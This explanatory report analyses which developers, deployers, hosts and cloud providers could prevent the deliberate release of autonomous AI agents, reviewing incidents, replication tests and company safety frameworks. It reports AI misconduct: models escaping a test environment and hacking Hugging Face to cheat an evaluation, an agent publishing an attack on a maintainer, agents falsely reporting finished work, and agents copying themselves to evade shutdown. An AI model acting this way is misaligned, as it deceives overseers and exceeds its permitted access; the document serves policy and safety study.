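# Who must prevent the deliberate release of autonomous AI: the duties of developers and deployers

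## What is deliberate release of an autonomous AI, and who could prevent it?

Deliberate release of an autonomous AI means starting an AI agent with the intention that no human will direct it or be able to stop it. The person or organisation that does this is the releaser. A releaser would rarely own everything needed for the release. One company trains the model, another may rent out the computers, and somebody else may have altered the model. Each could prevent a release in some circumstances, and each could argue, with some justification, that another should do it. Company safety policies, decisions about publishing models and several bodies of law all bear on whose duty it is.

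An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines the term in much the same way. An agent is built around a model, and the model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. People can copy weights like any other file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without asking the company that trained it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra data, can fit a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

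### What does not count as deliberate release

The AI industry already uses the word "release" for something else. Bengio and colleagues define a model release in their glossary as making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify. When a company launches a new agent as a product for paying customers, the customers tell the agent what to do, and the company can still watch it and switch it off.

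Publishing a model's weights comes closer to deliberate release, because the publisher gives up some control over the model. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them. The publisher has not started an agent and may sincerely hope that nobody misuses the model. Publication still raises a question of duty, because a later releaser might depend entirely on it, but it is a separate act from the release and is usually done by a different party.

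An AI can also escape without anyone releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI wanted the models contained and pledged to support a joint investigation, whereas an operator who had released an AI deliberately would be the person least likely to help.

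Abandonment is a less familiar case that resembles deliberate release. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep trading and paying their own bills after the owner dies or loses the keys. To an outsider, such an agent might look the same as a released one, but a rule against deliberate release would not cover it because nobody chose that outcome.

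The closest match to deliberate release in the literature is what Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call "launch-and-detach", in which a developer starts an agent that can fund and sustain itself, and from then on nobody in particular directs or controls it. They place this at the far end of a scale from agents that are trivial to stop because a human sponsor supplies their accounts and computing. They also distinguish developers who share funds with their agents, and can restrain them by withdrawing the money, from developers who leave each agent its own funds and keep neither control nor profit. Only the second group has carried out a deliberate release. The first group is running a business, perhaps recklessly, but still has some control over its agents.

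A release does not have to succeed to count as deliberate release. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A releaser can give up control of an agent while the cloud company can still turn off the machines it runs on. Deliberate release is therefore an act defined by the releaser's intent, and loss of control is one possible result. A duty to prevent the act must apply before anyone knows whether the agent would keep running.

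### Who is in a position to see or stop it

| Actor | What it does | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Its own test results; requests and outputs while it runs the model itself | Access to its own service; publication of the weights |
| Modifier | Further trains or alters someone else's model | Its own changes and their effects, if it tests for them | The passing on of the altered model |
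| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority | The task, the tools, the agent's actions | The agent, while it keeps the means to do so |
| Model host | Offers weights for download | The files and their descriptions | Further downloads from its own site |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computers | Accounts, payments, patterns of machine use | The machines it owns |

One firm may fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The EU AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist at home can be a deployer in the ordinary sense but not the legal one.

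*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says of AI supply chains in general that a party can usually see and control only what it manages directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users know best what they will do with a system but may not know about weaknesses that others found further up the chain. Better documentation would close much of that gap if users were honest, but it would help little with deliberate release. The developer may know what the model can do, but only the releaser knows what it will be used for, and the releaser has a strong reason to hide that.

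*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes from the same facts that it is unfair to place every obligation on one party, because that party becomes liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The strength of this argument depends on how the releaser obtained the model.

### Four routes to a release

**In Route A, a customer pays for online access to the model.** The model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents, so every request from the customer's agent passes through the developer's service. Bengio and colleagues write that someone in the developer's position can inspect inputs and outputs, read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, keep logs, flag unusual activity, filter content and shut the system down. They also warn that these measures are imperfect, especially against people who try to defeat them. Some developers let customers fine-tune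 a model through the same service. A customer who does this becomes a modifier, but the developer still has access to the altered model.

On this route, the developer sees many requests but learns little from each one, because a request to rent a server or answer an email looks the same whatever is behind it. If the customer uses another company's application, that company holds the account details, and the developer may see only traffic from a business client. Still, this is the only route on which the developer can act after the agent has started, at least while the agent depends on the developer's model.

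**Route B: someone who downloads published weights.** The developer's last decision is whether to publish the weights. They may then pass through a host such as Hugging Face, and perhaps through a modifier who strips out the refusals and uploads the result without intending to release an autonomous AI. The host can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users but a weak one against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Whoever runs the model controls the logs, filters and shutdown switches from route A, and on this route that person is the releaser.

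Nearly all AI deployments rely on the large cloud companies for processing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), so a cloud provider is the outsider most likely to notice a release. Qu and colleagues suggest that monitoring for unusual patterns in how programs acquire computing power could help. But that reliance on cloud companies describes ordinary businesses, and someone who deliberately releases an AI may own the hardware or use a decentralised network designed to resist interference. On such networks, Hu and Fangting write, responsibility is spread across model providers, chip makers and computing networks, none of which can see inside the agent or stop it.

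**Route C** is release by an insider at the developer. An employee with access to the weights, or to the systems on which the company runs its own agents, doesn't need a customer account or a download page. The developer is then the employer, the model's owner and the deployer, and is often the only party that could notice anything. The argument about fairness has little force here, because one company knows and controls almost everything relevant. But if the company's leadership chose to release an agent, nobody inside would have the authority to prevent it, and the duty would have to fall on someone outside.

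**Route D: a thief of weights.** An outsider steals weights that the developer meant to keep. Before the theft, prevention depends on the developer's security. Afterwards the position is much like route B, with cloud providers as the main remaining check and model hosts involved only if the thief puts the weights on a public site. A developer that chose to publish its weights can fairly be asked whether that was wise, but a victim of theft made no such choice and can be asked only whether its protection was good enough. The thief may also sell the weights to someone else, who then releases the AI.

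### Why anyone would do it

Bengio and colleagues name three motives for directing an AI system to undermine human control: malice, the belief that less human control over AI would be good, and ethical concern for the AI. As people grow attached to AI systems, some may want to lift the restrictions on them. On the second motive, Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Qu and colleagues add profit and open-ended experimentation, comparing the latter to the early days of Bitcoin and of the free-software project GNU. Profit differs from the other motives because a person who wants the income has a reason to keep control of the money.

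Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* say that nobody knows how common any of these motives is, and the second also doubts whether people who hold them could direct future systems in this way. But the number of such people may matter less than usual because, according to Bengio, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough if safeguards were inadequate.

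A releaser's motives affect which defences could work. Qu and colleagues point out that someone acting out of conviction or curiosity may not fear a lawsuit. A law aimed only at releasers might therefore not deter such people. A filter trained to spot fraud or weapons might also miss someone who believes they are being kind to the AI.

### Whether an intended loss of control is a loss of control

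Most writing on AI systems beyond human control uses the phrase "loss of control", but authors disagree about whether it covers cases that someone intended. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) describes scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A diagram in the report separates passive cases, where people gradually stop overseeing systems they trust, from active ones, where the systems' behaviour undermines control. It then divides the active cases by whether someone designed or instructed the systems to behave that way. Deliberate release is one of the intentional cases. Researchers have focused mostly on unintentional cases, and the report found little work on safeguards against intentional ones.

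The 2026 edition still discusses intentional cases but classifies the whole subject under "malfunctions". Its glossary defines a malfunction as a system failing to operate as its developer or user intended, and malicious use as using something to cause harm on purpose. If someone uses published weights to release an agent out of concern for its welfare, this is not malicious use, because the user means no harm. The agent also does what its user intended, so the release could be a malfunction only if it went against the developer's intentions, and the developer may have had none about that use.

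In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explicitly limit their study to active loss of control that no human intended, which excludes deliberate release. They take the developer's point of view and count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Their conclusion that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible" therefore applies to systems that escape the control of people trying to keep it. Some of their material is still relevant to deliberate release, since they examine autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy and sustain itself, which would make an agent harder to stop regardless of who wanted it running.

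Evidence that a model would not turn against its overseers unprompted is much less reassuring when someone may release it deliberately. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the access it needs. A releaser can try to create the propensity by instructing the model to act harmfully, and can try to provide the access by choosing where it runs.

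Other definitions of loss of control vary. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) accept that it may be intentional, with or without human help, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collected many more definitions and warned that the lack of a common one could undermine the laws now being built on the term. One of their examples is a US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Several of its criteria depend on whether an AI system departs from what its "designers or operators" instructed or intended. A released agent that obeys its operator would not count as loss of control under those criteria, unless the designer's wishes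 count separately. It could still count under another criterion, which covers systems that subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

How a developer classifies deliberate release determines which safeguards it uses. A developer that treats it as misuse will focus on controlling customers' use, through account checks, refusals and filters, and on securing its model weights. One that treats it as loss of control will focus on the model, testing whether it deceives its overseers or resists correction, and limiting what it may do. But an obedient model could pass all of those tests and still carry out a release at its user's request.

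## Has it happened, and could a released agent keep itself running?

Several people have let AI agents run with almost no supervision, and a few have set out to launch agents that nobody owns. Most of them could still have intervened, so their cases don't count as deliberate release, but it was often hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for the agent.

### Agents that people left to themselves

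In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because Matplotlib bars contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of insecurity. A few days later, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody had claimed the agent and that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it.

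The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to memory, messaging and other tools. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so even a developer that monitored its own service perfectly would have seen only part of what the agent was doing.

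Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. None of these would make the incident a deliberate release. The operator read the agent's blog, sent it messages and could have switched it off, but left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub then became inactive.

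No named person took responsibility for the agent. It had also approached SymPy, a mathematics library whose AI rules were based on the assumption that a human was responsible for each contribution. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) quotes a complaint from SymPy's mailing list that "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

An attacker used an AI agent to try to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. In July 2026, while the intrusion was still going on, a security firm found hundreds of the attacker's files on an exposed server. Hunt.io (2026) reported in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* that Hermes, an open-source agent, carried out much of the attack. Hermes can ask for human approval before it runs a potentially dangerous command, but the attacker had turned that off. The agent explored the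 ministry's network and looked for ways to gain more control over its machines.

The logs also show the operator telling the agent to catalogue a folder of documents and personnel records. Switching off approval removed the check on each action, but a human still chose the agent's tasks, so this was not a release either. Hunt.io found no evidence that the files had left the network. It saw signs that the operators spoke Chinese but did not link them to a known group. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry had not publicly acknowledged the intrusion.

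Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who gave Hermes similar freedom. When the first attempt failed, the agent searched for other known software flaws on its own.

Any of these agents could look to a victim like one that nobody controls. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed the July break-in described earlier on an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

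### Agents built to have no owner

Nous Research, the company that later released Hermes, had come closer to a deliberate release in late 2024. Its paper *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* presents TEE_HEE, an agent that had its own account on the social network X and could send and receive the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its makers wanted to prove that no human was directing the agent after the initial setup, so they gave it exclusive control of the account.

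Agents of this kind can rely on a sealed area inside a computer chip. Hu and Fangting explain that the agent creates its own passwords there, and nobody, including the person who launched it, can extract them or sign in its place. The launcher therefore loses the power to direct the agent, which meets half of the definition of deliberate release. Whoever runs the computer can still turn the agent off, and X can suspend its account. If the design worked, TEE_HEE's makers could no longer direct it, but they had announced the project under their own name, so there was somebody to ask about it.

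In Spore.fun, a later experiment, agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets reproduce and compete. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes them as paying for their own computing, with no human able to stop them. But Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and that a change in a platform's rules could cut it off. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sustaining agent yet existed.

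An agent beyond anyone's control can still run out of money, but that may not stop it permanently. Hu and Fangting observe that anyone can revive such an agent by sending it a small sum, as long as the network that holds its funds keeps running. That person need not be the releaser or even know who the releaser was.

In early 2026 a developer who goes by Sigil published Automaton, software for an agent that pays for its own computing and copies itself, with "No human operator required". Publishing the software, like publishing weights, is not in itself a deliberate release. Sigil also mentions buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, so an agent running there would still depend on a hosting provider even if it had no operator.

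### What tests of replication have found

An agent that can copy itself is harder to stop, because switching off one machine may leave copies running on others. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which a family of copies survives if new copies start faster than people can take the old ones down. Researchers have tested parts of this ability to self-copy since at least 2023, mostly on agents that had no human help.

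In RepliBench (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of their original location, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. To pass, it needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds in 7% of tries meets that standard, but it would almost never complete several such tasks in a row. Because the institute scored the tasks separately, RepliBench did not measure whether a model could do the whole job.

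In a July 2025 experiment, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. The agents had to keep an online service running under heavy demand on a cluster of linked computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models in the same family carried a higher risk of replication, and that models that reasoned explicitly tended to be more restrained.

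Instructions also affected how often models copied themselves. In the same kind of test, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 90% of runs under the standard instructions but in only 20% when the instructions limited resources. Anthropic's Claude models stopped copying themselves under those limits. This is reassuring about deployers who set such limits, but someone deliberately releasing an agent would leave them out.

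The laboratory's February 2026 report, version 1.5, added a harder experiment, in which the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. Adding copies to the same group helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent had to set up a separate group elsewhere on the cluster.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 model configurations, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. Eighteen launched copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs. Mistral Small launched copies in every run but never escaped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often launched far more copies than it needed and escaped in only 20% of runs.

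These results are of limited use for judging a release. The researchers provided the computers and the means to start new copies, so the agents did not have to earn money or open accounts. The replication experiment also included no model newer than mid-2025, although other parts of the report tested later ones.

In their review of the evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues assessed whether two replication studies measured the right ability, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. One study, by Pan and colleagues (2025), supported the claim that models can replicate, while the other, RepliBench, was evidence against it. Air and colleagues report that in Pan's test a small open-weight model succeeded 70% of the time, but the model already had access to the target computer.

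Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the evidence for and against it was weak. The rating describes the strength of the evidence and does not estimate how likely replication is. It is based on systems available up to mid-2025.

A newer test of the whole sequence, published in May 2026 by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade, helps settle the conflict. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there without human help. Some models refused the task in many runs, so the table shows the results with and without refusals.

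| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models did not copy theirs, which stay with their developers. The researchers gave them a Qwen model's weights to copy instead. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and spread from one server to three others, across three continents, in under three hours.

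Breaking in was often easier than making the copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target server in 30 of the 47 runs where it did not refuse. Of those 30, it started copying in 15 and finished in 9. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at the copying stage to the agent running out of room in its working memory or to file transfers that took too long. Better supporting software might fix both problems without improving the model.

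On Uuk and colleagues' scale, "weakly plausible" now seems a better rating than "speculative". RepliBench tested the steps separately. The new test covers the complete sequence, and its agents had to gain the access that Pan's agents already had. But the conditions were artificial. Each server had one easy flaw and no real defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle in the real world to be finding vulnerable servers with chips powerful enough to run the model.

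The tests' use of easy targets is less reassuring than it was in May. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face through two previously unknown software flaws, according to The Record. The models were not trying to replicate, but they showed that the break-in stage can work against a real company. None of the replication tests covers the models that leading developers have released since the spring, and Claude Opus's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

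### What a releaser can supply

Before launch, a releaser can give an agent the money, accounts and computers that an agent escaping by itself would have to find. Air and colleagues consider finding a vulnerable server the most serious obstacle, but a releaser can simply rent a server. They put the cost of one that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, so $10,000 would keep the agent running for roughly seven to fourteen months without it having to earn anything or copy itself.

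Qu and colleagues calculated that an agent can last indefinitely only if its expected income covers the cost of running its model, tools and servers, plus transaction fees and failed attempts. They doubted that agents could do this reliably, partly because the best one had completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. That figure dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer agents could earn. But even an agent that does the work well has to find customers and make a profit. If it relies on a developer's online service, it would also stop working if the developer cut it off. To avoid that, a releaser would need published or stolen weights, and might have to accept a less capable model.

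A little human help also matters in setting up accounts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Setting up the email accounts took significant human help, though one agent eventually managed it after hours of trial and error. The agents seldom planned work for themselves and kept asking their owners for instructions, even when told to act independently. Someone releasing an agent could open the accounts and write a detailed plan beforehand.

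But the releaser's help stops at launch, and some of the failures Shapira and colleagues saw happened after that point. Scheduled tasks often did not run, and people had to notice and restart them. Some agents obeyed strangers, and several reported finishing work they had not done. One disabled its own email program while trying to keep a secret. Each of these agents had an owner who could repair the damage, whereas a released agent would have to recover by itself.

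A releaser could prepare for some of this by starting several copies with different cloud companies, so that one breakdown would not stop them all. None of the replication tests gave an agent such a start. Their success rates therefore understate what an agent could do with a willing human's help, at least at the beginning. To find out how long such an agent would last, researchers would need to give one money, working accounts and several servers, and then leave it alone.

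## What do AI companies' safety frameworks require?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have since published theirs. None of the four has a threshold for deliberate release, although a promise to prevent it would belong in a document that sets out what a company will do before it launches a dangerous model. Three of the companies used to have a threshold for autonomous replication, which would have covered part of the problem, but they dropped or downgraded it.

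### How a threshold works

The frameworks share a basic sequence. The company first describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, which is called a threat model. It then designs tests for the abilities involved, decides which results will trigger precautions and what those precautions will be, and gives someone the power to decide whether the model can go ahead.

In one threat scenario in the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, an AI system helps attackers break into an organisation with typical security, causing mass casualties or heavy financial losses. The system makes the break-in much cheaper or faster than it would be without advanced AI. To test for this risk, Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category of challenge, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally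 rates it "high" risk and holds back the planned deployment while it runs harder tests.

The rating becomes firm if the model can, for example, break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Meta can then deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes that decision. A further rating, "critical", also restricts development. It applies when merely continuing to build the model could contribute to a catastrophe, or when no safeguard would make the planned deployment safe enough.

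Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical capability level, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full round of tests. If a model reaches the critical level, Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the argument before the model goes to outside users.

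Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. In October 2024 it decided that predefined tests might miss new risks, and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, and mostly describes what a developer should be able to argue without specifying how to make it true. The company publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility creates a problem, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

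In all of these frameworks, the later steps depend on the threat model. A company that has not considered somebody releasing an agent on purpose has no reason to test for the abilities that person would need it to have. Meta's framework includes some of these abilities under fraud. It lists AI that opens and runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts, and AI that moves money through chains of wallets and bank accounts with little human help. An agent could use the same abilities to keep itself running, but Meta assesses them there for their value to scammers.

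### What became of the replication thresholds

Anthropic's first policy treated "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had included replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for the stricter ASL-3 standard. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has neither a threshold nor a checkpoint for replication.

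Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, included an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. A released agent would need roughly these abilities. The current framework has no such level, and its version history gives only dates for the second and third editions, with no reason for the removal.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" alongside risks such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which are risks that could be severe but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI can keep studying a research category, but a high score in one does not trigger safeguards as it would in a tracked category.

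The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a company, still tests for replication under its own framework. The previous section describes its experiments with agents that had to keep a service running.

Anthropic's explanation was reasonable in 2024. A model that sometimes copies itself in a laboratory is not necessarily dangerous, and a threshold set too low would have forced the company to spend effort on the wrong models. But the explanation covers only the levels Anthropic first considered. A higher threshold might still be useful, and models have improved a great deal since then.

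Models seem to become able to replicate before they can automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds then in force, although it added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Yet in the test by Air and colleagues, the same model usually copied another model onto a hacked server, though only against easy targets. Anthropic could argue that its threshold for automated research now covers replication, because a model able to replace a team of AI researchers could surely rent a server and copy files. But a company that waits for the research threshold may act well after its models have become useful to a releaser.

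### What the current frameworks cover

Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The misalignment threshold is the most relevant to deliberate release because it applies to systems that could carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The policy therefore still applies when a human orders the sabotage.

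The rest of the definition is much narrower. People must rely heavily on the system, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets. The sabotage must also substantially and irreversibly increase the likelihood of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside the major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in governments. The definition would cover an employee who told the company's research agents to corrupt the next model, but not a customer who set an agent running on a rented server and threw away the password, because nobody relies on that agent and it has no special access.

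The threshold for automated research covers more people. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's products or stolen weights. This would include someone who deliberately releases an autonomous AI, if the release was likely to end in catastrophe. But the threshold is high, since Anthropic will consider it met when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate.

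Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separately claims that there is a low risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", in which someone intentionally gives a model harmful goals. This only partly overlaps with deliberate release, because someone could also release a model whose goals nobody had tampered with.

Google's framework separates human misuse from misbehaviour by the model. It defines misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, and sets critical capability levels in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The misuse rules would cover someone who deliberately releases an agent only if the agent was meant for one of those purposes, or was capable enough in one of them that the safeguards were already in place. A release out of sympathy or curiosity could easily fall outside them.

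The other part of Google's framework covers machine-learning research and misalignment. Its lowest level describes a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The possible safeguards include limiting what the model can access, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave well. All of these depend on someone trying to oversee the model, and a released agent has no overseer.

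Google comes closest to addressing deliberate release when it warns that the theft of highly capable models makes it more likely that someone will deploy them "without adequate control and oversight". This is a reason to protect model weights better, which Google recommends at its two higher research levels. But the warning is only about stolen models, and a customer can remove control and oversight from an agent without stealing anything.

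Of the three companies, only Meta treats loss of control as a separate risk area, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The definition applies whether or not a human intended this to happen, so it would cover the successful deliberate release of a powerful agent.

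Meta's tests are narrower than its definition and currently focus on two outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate an AI before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. The scenarios that could lead to these outcomes include AI development that moves too fast for the company's testing, models that behave differently when tested, and models that disable or evade their monitors. In each scenario, the people in charge want the controls to work. Meta adds that other threat models may be just as important but need more research before it can measure them rigorously.

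Even a measurable version of deliberate release might not qualify for Meta's framework. Meta includes a risk only if it can identify a plausible path to it, the outcome would be catastrophic, it could not happen without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. A released agent might do only minor damage for months. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. That makes sense for most such harms, but a gradual start would give a released agent time to spread.

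A footnote in Meta's framework gives a good reason to worry about well-meant releases. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm from loss of control would eventually come from a system "ceasing to perform as intended", because it thinks it unrealistic to expect a system nobody can correct to always do what people wanted. If that is right, giving an agent harmless instructions before releasing it provides little assurance of safety, since nobody could correct the agent when it started to misinterpret them.

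OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting its framework because the document, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, named two developments that had underlined the growing risks: OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

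OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds two weeks later. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A model like that could also help a released agent obtain computers, so the cyber threshold covers some of the risk that a replication threshold would address, but not the risk from an agent whose releaser has already paid for the computers.

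The safeguards OpenAI introduced in August could be useful against a release. Its new monitoring checks every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Constantin reports that OpenAI has applied it since August 7 whenever Astra uses tools, as agents do. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties precautions to a model's capability fails in the same way whenever the company underestimates that capability.

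| Framework | Is replication covered? | Is human intent covered? | Who must act? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No threshold or checkpoint | Yes, for weapons, for sabotage in high-stakes settings and for highly capable research models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Voluntary; the board approves changes |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No level for it | Yes, mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | An internal governance body | Company policy; Google reviews it at least yearly |
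| Meta, version 2 | Not among the outcomes it now concentrates on | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks; in its main loss-of-control scenarios, nobody intends the loss | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Company policy; Meta reviews it at least yearly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Research category only | Yes, for misuse in tracked areas such as cyberattacks | OpenAI's leadership | Company policy; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |

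Everyone in the "who must act" column works for the developer, as one would expect in a company policy. The frameworks therefore give no task to the cloud provider, the model host or the customer.

### Insiders

Safeguards built into the public product may not apply to an insider at the developer. Anthropic has the most demanding proposal for insiders. For models that cross the automated-research threshold, it recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access gain no significant help in causing catastrophic harm. It expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls or monitoring that limit the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around it.

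This is the only provision in the three 2026-era texts from Anthropic, Google and Meta that covers a threat from a chief executive. It would be very relevant to a release ordered by a company's leader, when nobody inside the company has the authority to object. But Anthropic lists it among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

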